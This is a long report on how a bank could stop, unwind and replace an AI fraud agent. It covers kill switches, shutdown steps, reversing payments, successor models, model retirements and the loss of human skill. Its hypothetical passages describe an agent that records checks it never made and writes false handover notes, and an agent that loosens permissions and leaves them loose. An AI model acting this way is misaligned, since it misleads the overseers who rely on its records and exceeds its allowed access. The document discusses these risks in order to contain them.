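A good fallback also reduces the evidence a manager needs before stopping the agent. Suppose that stopping the fraud agent for a day costs the bank £200,000 in overtime and compensation, and that leaving a faulty agent on for a day costs £1 million. Stopping it is then worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 20%. If a good fallback cuts the cost of stopping to £50,000, the threshold drops to 5%, and the head of the fraud desk can act on one investigator's unconfirmed report of a fault. Real managers won't have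 such neat figures. They may also hesitate more than these calculations would justify, because people notice stuck payments more than a disaster that was avoided.

### What the 72% figure measures

It is unclear how many banks have a usable kill switch. American Banker's June 2026 article *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* took its headline figure from a survey that had no question about whether banks had one.

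Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April. Their employers ranged from community banks with under $1 billion in assets to institutions with over $50 billion, and about six in ten respondents were directors, vice presidents or top executives. The survey asked, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" and respondents picked one of four answers. About 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The rest chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks.

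The answers compare each bank's weaknesses with one another. Someone whose bank had no kill switch might still have picked regulatory reporting, and someone whose bank had a decent one might have picked kill switches because the other three areas were in better shape. So the true share of banks without a kill switch could be well above or below 34%. The survey also counted people rather than banks, and some of them may work for the same bank.

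Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products and advice to banks, so it benefits if they feel unprepared. Duffus and May both work there, and their remark that few banks have decided who may stop a faulty system is a professional judgement, not a survey result. The survey does show that many senior bankers consider stopping AI a weak point. Asked separately which structural dependency posed the greatest systemic risk to their AI operations, 21% chose the lack of an exit strategy.

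### Slowing an agent before stopping it

The Financial Stability Board's June draft uses "kill switch" for mechanisms ranging from a complete shutdown, which firms can use to disable trading algorithms, to a graduated change from autonomous to human operation. Sultan Meghji, a technology consultant and former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker about a similar progression of slowing the agent down, restricting what it can do, requiring human approval, and only then stopping it.

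On the fraud desk, the bank could start by letting the agent close at most 100 alerts an hour, which would cap the damage while someone investigated. It could then remove the agent's right to close alerts but let it go on preparing files, so that the investigators could keep clearing 600 alerts a day. Requiring approval for every closure would be less safe than it sounds, because the thirty investigators would have to approve 3,400 closures a day. Each would have to approve one every four minutes, with no time left for the 600 harder cases.

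Partial measures work best when an agent is performing poorly in a way the bank understands. If the agent may have falsified its checks, the files it prepared are suspect too. If an attacker has the agent's login, the bank should cut the agent off completely.

The early stages also have to start quickly. Meghji pointed out that an agent can follow one bad action with a thousand more in 20 seconds. No manager can react in that time, so the bank needs automatic limits, such as a cap on the total value of payments the agent can release in an hour. The FSB suggests that firms define triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another. Meghji thinks most institutions using AI haven't defined what abnormal behaviour looks like. If so, nobody would use the switch until the damage was done.

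### How Knight Capital made a fault worse

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, the software that sent its orders to exchanges malfunctioned for 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The software was conventional, but it acted faster than Knight's staff could work out what was wrong, and the owners of an AI agent could easily face the same problem.

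*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the fault to a feature called Power Peg. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The firm had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the router's servers. In 2005 it moved the function that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the feature.

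In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router, which ran on eight servers. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders without registering that they had already gone through. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

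Staff saw the positions building up but didn't know the cause, and they tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they undid the latest change, a natural first step when software fails, by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. But incoming orders still carried the signal that activated Power Peg, so those seven servers began running it too.

Knight could have disconnected the router from the exchanges and looked for the cause afterwards. But it had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The router also had no automatic shutdown, although one trading group had one for some of its strategies. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

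A bank would make a similar mistake if it reverted to an older prompt or model while the agent could still send payments. The older version might not work with tools that engineers had changed since. Cutting the agent's connection to the payment system is cruder, but its effect is much easier to predict.

### An orderly stop, followed through one refund

Suppose the imaginary bank also lets its agent refund customers for fraudulent card payments. For each refund, the agent checks the claim, pays the customer, asks the shop's bank for the money through the card network, texts the customer and closes the case. At 10:40 one morning, an investigator discovers that the agent has approved several refunds without making the checks it recorded as done. The agent is partway through a £640 refund at the time.

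At 10:42 the head of the fraud desk decides to stop the agent and records the time, the reason and whether the order covers only refunds or all the agent's work. Duffus and May advise deciding in advance who can take a system offline, what conditions trigger that decision and who explains the failure to the regulator. They also warn that a named owner has no real authority if the supplier's contract doesn't grant it.

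Staff then block new tasks. Claims and alerts will keep arriving, so the bank needs to send them to a queue where people or another system can pick them up. Neither step affects the £640 refund, which the agent has already begun.

The next step is to find everything still running. The agent may work as twenty identical copies to keep up with demand, and any copy may have started sub-agents, which carry out parts of a task. There may also be scheduled jobs, such as one the agent has set to resend, at 11:00, any refund that the payment system has not confirmed. If staff stop all twenty copies but miss that job, the customer could receive £640 twice. The FSB advises firms to give each agent its own identifier, which would make this search much quicker.

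Once staff know what is running, they revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. Closing a program doesn't cancel its keys, so an overlooked copy could keep making payments. Some access systems can withdraw permissions in real time. If the software that compiles the weekly fraud figures shares the agent's login, revoking that login will stop the software too. Staff also need their own access to the card network before they cancel the agent's, or nobody at the bank can finish the refund. If an attacker controls the agent, the bank should revoke the credentials first and accept that more work will be left half-finished.

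Staff can now list the unfinished actions, using the records of the systems the agent acted on rather than its own notes. For the refund, they find this:

| Where staff look | What they find |
|---|---|
| Payment system | £640 paid to the customer at 10:41 |
| Case database | Refund "in progress" |
| Card network | No claim received |
| Text message provider | No message sent |
| Scheduled jobs | A retry due at 11:00, now cancelled |

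The agent had sent the refund but stopped before recording the confirmation. Anyone who looked only at the case database would probably pay the customer again. Engineers can prevent this by giving every refund a unique reference that the payment system accepts only once.

A person then has to complete, reverse or hold each unfinished action. The investigator who takes on the refund repeats the agent's checks, because the bank doubts them, and finds that the claim is genuine. So the investigator completes the refund by filing the claim with the card network and texting the customer. If the claim had been false, the bank would have had to reverse the payment. If the investigator couldn't tell, the case would go on hold, with a date for the next decision so that it didn't join another backlog.

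The bank also has to reconcile its records. Suppose the payment system shows 52 refunds that morning, worth £31,400, while the case database shows 51, worth £30,760. The difference is the £640 refund, and the totals match once the investigator has corrected its entry. If they still didn't match, the bank would know it had missed something.

Meanwhile, staff preserve the agent's logs, prompt and memory, and note which version of the model it used. They should start copying as soon as the agent stops, particularly if the provider deletes logs after a set period. The FSB suggests recording, among other things, the tools and data an agent used, its reasoning at each decision point, and how it interpreted success. The bank can preserve these only if it was already recording them.

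The remaining cases go to whoever takes over the work. Each case needs a short account of what has happened, what the agent has promised the customer, and when the next deadline is.

Few people will get through all this smoothly the first time. "A kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control," Sumeet Chabria, who runs a consultancy, told American Banker. Chabria and Meghji both sell advice to companies, but a rehearsal needn't be expensive. The bank could stop one copy of the agent on a quiet afternoon and try to account for every refund that copy had open, which might well reveal the 11:00 retry.

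### Reversing what the agent did

EthicAI's advice to sort an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them is harder to follow than it sounds. Unblocking a card doesn't help a customer who has already been stranded at a petrol station, and most payments can't be erased but must be offset by a new, compensating transaction. If the bank has paid £640 on a false claim, it takes £640 back from the account, and both entries stay on the statement.

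A compensating transaction can fail. The customer may have closed the account or spent the money, and the bank may need legal grounds to take it back. A text message can't be unsent, so the bank can only send a correction.

The order of the reversals matters too. Suppose the agent has paid a customer's false claim for £640 and then recovered the money from the shop's bank. The bank should return the shop's money before it takes back the customer's payment. If the second step fails, the bank is £640 short, which is better than leaving the shop to bear the loss. Engineers often unwind linked transactions this way, undoing the most recent step first.

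The bank needs to work out these reversals in advance and give staff permission to make them, because the agent can't make them once it has lost its credentials.

Other actions, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger, cannot be usefully reversed. For agents that make financial transactions, the FSB suggests requiring approval by one or two people above a certain value. It also suggests having a person release payments so that the agent has no direct access to the payment system. This also makes the agent easier to stop, because staff can see and cancel payments that are waiting for release.

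### What stays behind

After the agent is gone, the bank still has the code it wrote, the decisions it made and the data it produced. According to DIGIT, the FSB's final report warns that increasingly autonomous systems could disrupt connected infrastructure. Some of that disruption may only appear later. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent's unexpected actions can create vulnerabilities that are hard to spot at the time. For example, an agent might loosen a permission to finish a task and never restore it.

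The fraud agent might have written a program that updates a list of suspicious shops every night. If the program runs under an engineer's account, it will keep running after the bank has revoked the agent's credentials. Knight's Power Peg code sat unused for nine years before it caused trouble. Leftover data can also cause losses. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test, and on the Monday one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data to generate prices. According to the SEC, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

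An agent's decisions can similarly keep having effects after it is stopped. If the agent marked a customer as trusted in March, that customer's payments may still skip review in October. The bank's monitoring software may also have been trained to treat alerts like the ones the agent closed as false alarms. If those alerts were about real fraud, the software will now miss similar cases, and replacing the agent won't fix the software.

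Staff can search for everything created or changed under the agent's identifier, provided the agent never worked through a person's account. They must then decide what to keep, rebuild or delete. Deleting everything at once would be risky because other systems may depend on some of it. It is safer to disable one item at a time, watch what stops working, and keep a copy.

### Checking the agent's handover notes

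In an ordinary withdrawal, the bank can ask the agent to summarise its open cases before it stops, which could save investigators days of reading. If the bank suspects misbehaviour, it shouldn't keep the agent running just to get a summary, and any notes the agent has already written may repeat its false records.

Comparing the notes with outside records should expose false entries, but staff also need to look for missing cases, because accurate notes can still leave out an important one. Comparing the number of the agent's cases in the payment system with the number in the notes would reveal the gap.

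The bank can't recheck everything immediately, but a random sample can show roughly how common false records are. If investigators recheck 60 closed alerts and find no false records, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. With 300 alerts, they can be equally confident that it is below 1%. That would still allow up to 34 false records among the 3,400 alerts the agent closes in a day. Investigators should therefore also recheck every large payment the agent released, starting with the most recent, which the bank has the best chance of recovering.

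## Can another model or agent take over the work?

Once the imaginary bank stops its fraud agent, 3,640 payments will be stuck by evening. Only another agent could handle 4,000 alerts a day without the bank having to raise fewer of them. The bank could replace just the model inside its agent or buy a new agent from another company. Either can be running quite quickly, but it takes longer to find out whether the replacement works as well as the original.

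### What has to move

| Part | At the fraud desk | How well it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Two years of additions to the prompt | Easily, if the bank has its own copy |
| Tool connections | Links to alerts, payment histories and text messages | Partly, because each provider has its own formats |
| Memory | The agent's notes on customers and cases | Depends on how the agent wrote them |
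| Permissions | Logins and the right to close alerts | Not at all, so the bank issues new ones |
| Test set | Past alerts with known answers | Completely |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training on the bank's own cases | The training examples move, but the trained model usually doesn't |

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to suit one customer, and the result normally stays on the provider's servers. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same date as the model they came from, so a bank can lose that work without changing provider. OpenAI also let customers store prompts on its servers, but it scheduled that feature to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own code, which would have been much less work for a bank that already had its own copy.

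An ordinary software update can break an agent's tool connections. In September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent in which most of the built-in tools had new names or input formats. Customers who ran those tools on their own machines had 18 days to adapt before the old version shut down.

Memory is harder to judge, because a new model can read the old notes and still get less out of them. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had one small model store 48 invented histories and another answer questions from what it had stored. Facts in a fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", moved with almost no loss. With free-form notes, accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points when the notes moved from one model to the other, and fell by 13.3 when they moved the opposite way. Repairs to the notes without the original history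 never reached 90% of the new model's normal performance. With the history, 34 of 48 attempts reached that level in one direction. The models were much smaller than those a bank would probably use, so the exact figures may not carry over. No model can recover a fact that the notes left out, so the bank should also keep the original case records.

Giving the successor the whole history also has a drawback. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through long tasks, such as shopping within a budget, and found that the new model picked up the old one's habits. A strong model that inherited a weak one's history mentioned checking its work less often. In one pairing, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9% with a summary, though it did better still with its own history. When a weak model took over from a strong one,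 the full history worked best. A bank will usually move to a stronger model, so it should probably archive the full records and give the new agent summaries.

### What the EU Data Act covers

A bank in the EU has some legal help with the move, because the Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, gives customers of cloud services the right to switch provider or bring the work in-house. The Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and probably covers an agent that a provider runs on its own servers and sells over the internet. The contract can't require more than two months' notice. The provider must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running during the switch and then give the customer at least 30 more days to retrieve data. From 12 January 2027, it can no longer charge for switching.

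The customer can take its "exportable data", meaning the data it put into the service and the data generated by its use of the service. For the fraud desk, that should include the case notes and very likely the agent's memory. Exportable data excludes anything protected as the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets, which would normally exclude the model itself. Services largely custom-built for one customer are exempt from some of the duties, including the ban on switching charges.

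The act does not guarantee that the next agent will work as well. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, have to help the customer achieve comparable results after the move. The act also does not stop a provider from retiring a model. The right to 30 days of assistance is of little use if the provider can no longer pay its engineers.

### Why a working connection is not enough

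A newer model can be better on average and still get some things wrong that its predecessor got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these cases negative flips and found no signal that reliably predicts them. They can be common. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how well models judge whether a document answers a search query. Qwen 3.0 got 22.6% of the judgments wrong that Qwen 2.5 had got right.

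Reusing a prompt with another model seems to do little damage on average. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that accuracy on a reasoning test fell by an average of 1.4% when models were given prompts optimised for other models. But the fraud desk's prompt is also its policy, and an agent that applies one clause differently may treat a whole group of customers differently.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, ran a test close to what a bank would worry about. They gave three models the same persona, memories and rules, then put them in workplace scenarios, most of which included pressure to break a rule. The models followed the rules in 97.1%, 94.5% and 93.8% of runs. Two of the three possible swaps changed behaviour by more than chance would explain, but one of those results was borderline and the study did not correct for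 multiple comparisons. The persona and memories raised one model's compliance by 5.8 percentage points and made no clear difference to the other two.

These gaps are small, but the fraud agent closes 3,400 alerts a day, so a change of 2.5 percentage points would affect 85 of them. Asking the new agent whether it intends to follow the rules would not help either. Kang and colleagues asked this before each scenario, and every model expressed a strong commitment in every run.

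### Testing a replacement

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced the model in a service that handles 5.3 million customer-support chats a month. Verint began with models that had passed its checks on legal risk, bias and cost. It dropped two that couldn't reliably produce the required output format, then compared the rest with the old model on correctness, refusals, speed and style. Its main choice was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small Chinese model that anyone can download, which gave more correct answers than the old model and cost less.

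Verint used a model to grade the answers, but on the company's own questions even the best grader accepted about 37% of the wrong ones. So people graded a sample by hand, and the team used the grader's error rate to adjust its estimates. The bank should expect the same problem if it uses one agent to grade another. The bank's test is also harder than Verint's, because a fraud agent takes actions as well as answering questions.

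The fraud desk would start with past alerts for which it knows the right answer, preferably those that investigators decided themselves or in which fraud later came to light. If it used the old agent's decisions as the right answers, a successor would lose marks for correcting the old agent's mistakes. Each agent should see only what the bank knew when the alert came in. The test is worthless if the payment history includes a fraud report the customer made the following week. Customers' replies are hard to replay because they depend on what the agent asks, so staff may have to play the customers for part of the test.

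Suppose the bank runs both agents on 1,000 such alerts, with these results:

| Type of alert | Cases | Old agent's errors | New agent's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a familiar payee | 500 | 10 | 5 |
| Recent change of phone number | 400 | 12 | 4 |
| Older customer paying a new builder | 100 | 8 | 16 |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 25 |

The new agent performs better overall but makes twice as many errors on the builder payments, which may well include the largest losses. Some of the difference could be luck because a hundred cases is a small sample, so the bank should find more cases before it decides. It should also count frauds the agent let through separately from honest payments it held up, because the two kinds of error cost very different amounts.

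The bank should write down the error rate it will accept for each type of alert before it sees the results. An agent that passes can then run in parallel with the old one for a few weeks, which will show how it handles kinds of fraud that the past cases don't contain.

### Practising on retired versions

Companies already have to do a small version of this exit about once a year, because AI developers keep retiring old models. Casey and colleagues put the cycle at roughly 12 months. The notice varies a good deal:

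| Developer | Stated notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, perhaps two weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: notice on 14 October 2026, shutdown on 14 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
| Google | An earliest shutdown date for stable models, two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: notice on 2 November 2026, rerouting from 1 December |

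The Anthropic dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and the Google example comes from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. OpenAI gave only three months' notice of GPT-4.1's shutdown, although it promises six unless safety or compliance requires less. On OpenAI's community forum, one customer complained that the shutdown came "without required notice", and another asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until there was "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement".

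Even a model's retirement date can be hard to determine. Amazon's Bedrock service and part of Google's cloud set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's models. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asks why one Google page lists a date in October 2026 for that model when, according to another, Google has announced none.

Many developers don't replace a retired model until after it has been shut down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code for changes that moved software off a retired model, and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. Reviewers classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to live software, and some of the rest were in projects that nobody was using, so the 82% figure doesn't show how many applications broke. A bank with paid engineers would presumably do better, although popular projects were no more likely to switch on time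 than obscure ones.

Longer notice seems to help people move before the deadline. About 89% of moves off Anthropic's models came after the deadline, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Moving off that service also required more rewriting, which may have encouraged people to plan. Agents took more work to move than simple applications, with a median of 63 added lines of code compared with 6. Only 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation or test suite, so few of the projects appear to have tested the new model properly.

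A late change doesn't always produce an obvious failure. In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the software hid the error. One application for identifying dog breeds, for example, answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A fraud agent that handled errors the same way might close every alert or none.

Google avoids the sudden failure by sending requests for some retired models to a successor. On 8 October 2026 it announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been generally available for eight weeks, now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The customer's software keeps working, but on a different model that the customer may not have tested. Resellers sometimes do the same. In *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, James describes benchmark results suggesting that the hosting company Vercel was supplying a different model. Vercel replied that it had rerouted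 requests to prevent downtime.

If the bank buys its agent from a company that rents the model, that company may get 60 days' notice and give the bank only 20. A useful contract would name the model, require notice of any change and give the bank time to run its test set first. The bank could also rerun a few hundred test cases every week, in case nobody tells it about a change.

Each retirement gives the bank real figures for its exit plan, such as how many days the tests took and how many lines of the prompt needed rewriting. These figures will make the plan look somewhat better than it is, because most of these moves are to a newer model from the same company. In Kim's data, only 8% of the migrations that named a destination went to another provider.

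### Why two providers can fail together

A bank with contracts for two agents can still lose both at once, because they may share a cloud region, a network company or a login service. On 20 October 2025, a fault at an Amazon data-centre region in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including several British banks and the AI search company Perplexity. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, left many people unable to reach either ChatGPT or Claude. The bank therefore has to ask both providers what they rely on. Even if they share nothing, the second may not have enough spare capacity if all the first one's customers switch to it at once.

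The agents may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

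If N models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, which made them worth 1.4 independent forecasters. For two models with a correlation of 0.78, in the middle of the range for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, the formula gives 1.1, so the second model adds very little.

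*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such figures depend on what one counts as independent. Two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, even if neither model influenced the other. This is a fair criticism of claims that AI companies are all building the same thing. It matters less to the bank, which loses the same amount of money when both agents miss a fraud, whatever the reason.

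The bank can use the test it has already run to measure how much the two agents' errors overlap. The new agent made 25 errors. If 15 of them were on alerts that the old agent also got wrong, the two share most of their weaknesses, since unrelated errors would coincide on only one or two alerts. The new agent would still be a good fallback during an outage, but not if the bank were withdrawing the old agent for repeatedly missing a particular kind of fraud.

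### Running an open model in-house

The developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. This is similar to the software escrow that supervisors ask banks to consider, except that the bank doesn't have to wait for a supplier to fail. It can test the model against real alerts now, and no provider can retire its copy, reroute its requests or cut off access. The model will differ from the one inside the fraud agent, so it needs the full replacement test.

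An open model can be a useful fallback if it matches the agent it replaces, which may be a year old, even if it falls short of the best closed models. Casey and colleagues estimated that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a newer closed model, answered slightly more questions correctly than the open model Qwen3-32B, but Qwen3-32B still beat the closed model it replaced. Matching the old agent is therefore a realistic aim, at least for answering questions.

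The hardware needed depends heavily on the model's size. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at the usual precision, so it fits on one data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, as some open models have, would need at least seven such cards even when compressed to a quarter of its usual size. The bank could rent the cards, but it would then depend on a cloud provider again.

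Engineers may be harder to find than computers. They have to install the model, connect it to the alert system, fix security flaws and notice when it goes wrong at night. Keeping one engineer on duty around the clock takes about five people. A bank without these staff might pay another company to keep the open model ready, or share the cost with other banks. The bank might also rule out some models, since Verint eliminated many candidates in its own checks because of licences, bias or where the data would go.

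### Simpler fallbacks

An older version of the same model may not be a safe replacement, even though the bank has used it before. It may no longer work with the bank's current tools, and going back can lose more correct judgments than the upgrade did. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments under one prompt, while going back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. If the older version runs on a provider's servers, the provider will probably retire it next.

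Fixed rules are cruder but much easier to understand. The bank could automatically release a held payment if the customer has paid the same person before, the amount is under £200 and nobody has recently changed the phone number or address. Such a rule needs no AI provider, and the bank can test it on a year of past payments in an afternoon. Criminals can also work out the rule and get around it, for instance by sending several payments of £199, so it is safer to use for days than for months.

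A rule won't be enough if the fraud desk still gets 4,000 alerts a day. Even if the rule cleared 2,500 of them, 1,500 would remain for a team that can review 360. If the bank also went back to its old threshold, which would raise about 500 alerts a day, and the rule cleared 150 of those, 350 would remain. The 30 investigators could just manage that if each of them can still review 12 alerts a day from scratch.

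## Do people keep the skills to take the work back?

The fraud desk's simplest fallback assumes that each investigator can still review 12 alerts a day without the agent. Psychologists have doubted this kind of assumption for more than forty years. Researchers recently began testing it with AI, mostly on doctors and programmers, and their results conflict.

### The argument from 1983

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case for doubting that operators of automated industrial plants keep the skills to take over. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that people maintain through regular practice, which automation has removed. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs to be more skilled than usual. Someone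 who ran the plant well ten years ago but has only watched it since may now perform like a beginner.

Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have had those skills.

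Even a skilled person needs to know the current state of the work. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An investigator who took over from the fraud agent would need to know which scams were circulating that week.

The fraud desk only partly fits this argument. Bainbridge's operators mostly watched, but the investigators still decide the 600 hardest alerts every day, so they keep practising their judgement. They no longer practise finding the evidence, because the agent does that.

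### Polish doctors found fewer growths

A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the bowel, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The AI was on only some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the AI arrived.

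Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, working without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of six in every hundred, with a margin of error from about two to ten. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

The study did not randomly assign doctors' prior exposure to AI, so another change could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argued that doctors might have found less because they were busier or more tired.

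One of the study's figures gives this some support. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than before it was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. If doctors did no better with the AI than they had before it, a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may have lowered all the results. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had weakened the skills of doctors in the comparison groups. Their data can't show which explanation is right, and they later described the study as a way of generating hypotheses.

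A real fall could also reflect lost attention rather than lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment with ten breast-screening readers. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them. They still had the skill but used it less while the AI was on. If the Polish doctors had merely got into the habit of waiting for a mark on the screen, they might recover soon after losing the AI for good.

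### Two studies found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final figure was about the same as the first.

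*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) tracked doctors at one hospital in Japan for three years and analysed 4,712 patients, half of whom had examinations without AI. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at it improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the study team included developers of the AI system. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), critics pointed out that doctors in the study who worked without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those using it. They suspect that AI draws attention to trivial growths. A bank could be similarly misled if it counted the frauds its investigators caught without looking at how large they were.

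The Norwegian study is closer to a withdrawal than the Polish one, because it measured what doctors could do after the AI had been permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this may explain the different results, since any loss might disappear once people stop using AI. But their margin of error includes a fall among the experienced doctors from 28% to roughly 23%. The final figure also averages about 170 examinations per experienced doctor, so it would hardly show a loss that lasted only a fortnight, even though that fortnight could be the worst part of a stressed exit for a bank.

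### Pilots remember how to steer

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and turned off different automated systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two ever practised flying with all the main automatic aids off, yet most could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well.

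The pilots had more trouble working out where they were and what to do next. None had recently practised navigating without the flight computer, and when they had to do so in the simulator, only one completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Most could still operate the older navigation equipment, but several failed to follow the chart or keep track of their position.

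The researchers also introduced faults after secretly disabling the warnings. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with a faulty altimeter, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned height. Another test would have been difficult for anyone because all the airspeed readings were wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and eight triggered it at least four times.

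The study had no earlier scores to compare with these, so it can't show how much the pilots had forgotten. But Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that did measure forgetting. Researchers trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their ability to remember procedures, keep track of their position and recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are "no-brainers like tying shoes or riding a bike", whereas cognitive skills require people to stop and think.

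Reviewing a suspicious payment is almost entirely a cognitive skill. An investigator may still know how to open the payment history but forget to compare it with a recent change of phone number. Such errors could be hard to spot because the investigator would still clear alerts at a normal speed.

Paying attention may help preserve these skills. In the simulator, pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This suggests that an investigator who reads the agent's evidence critically will retain more skill than one who reads only its conclusion, although it doesn't prove that mind-wandering caused the errors.

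### Learning with the answer at hand

The doctors and pilots in these studies had learned their jobs before automation took over part of their work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested what happens when people have AI from the start. In the experiment, conducted for Anthropic, 52 mostly junior programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a software library they had never seen. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

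Anthropic reported that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people would need most if the AI failed. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could have been chance. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked better questions. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

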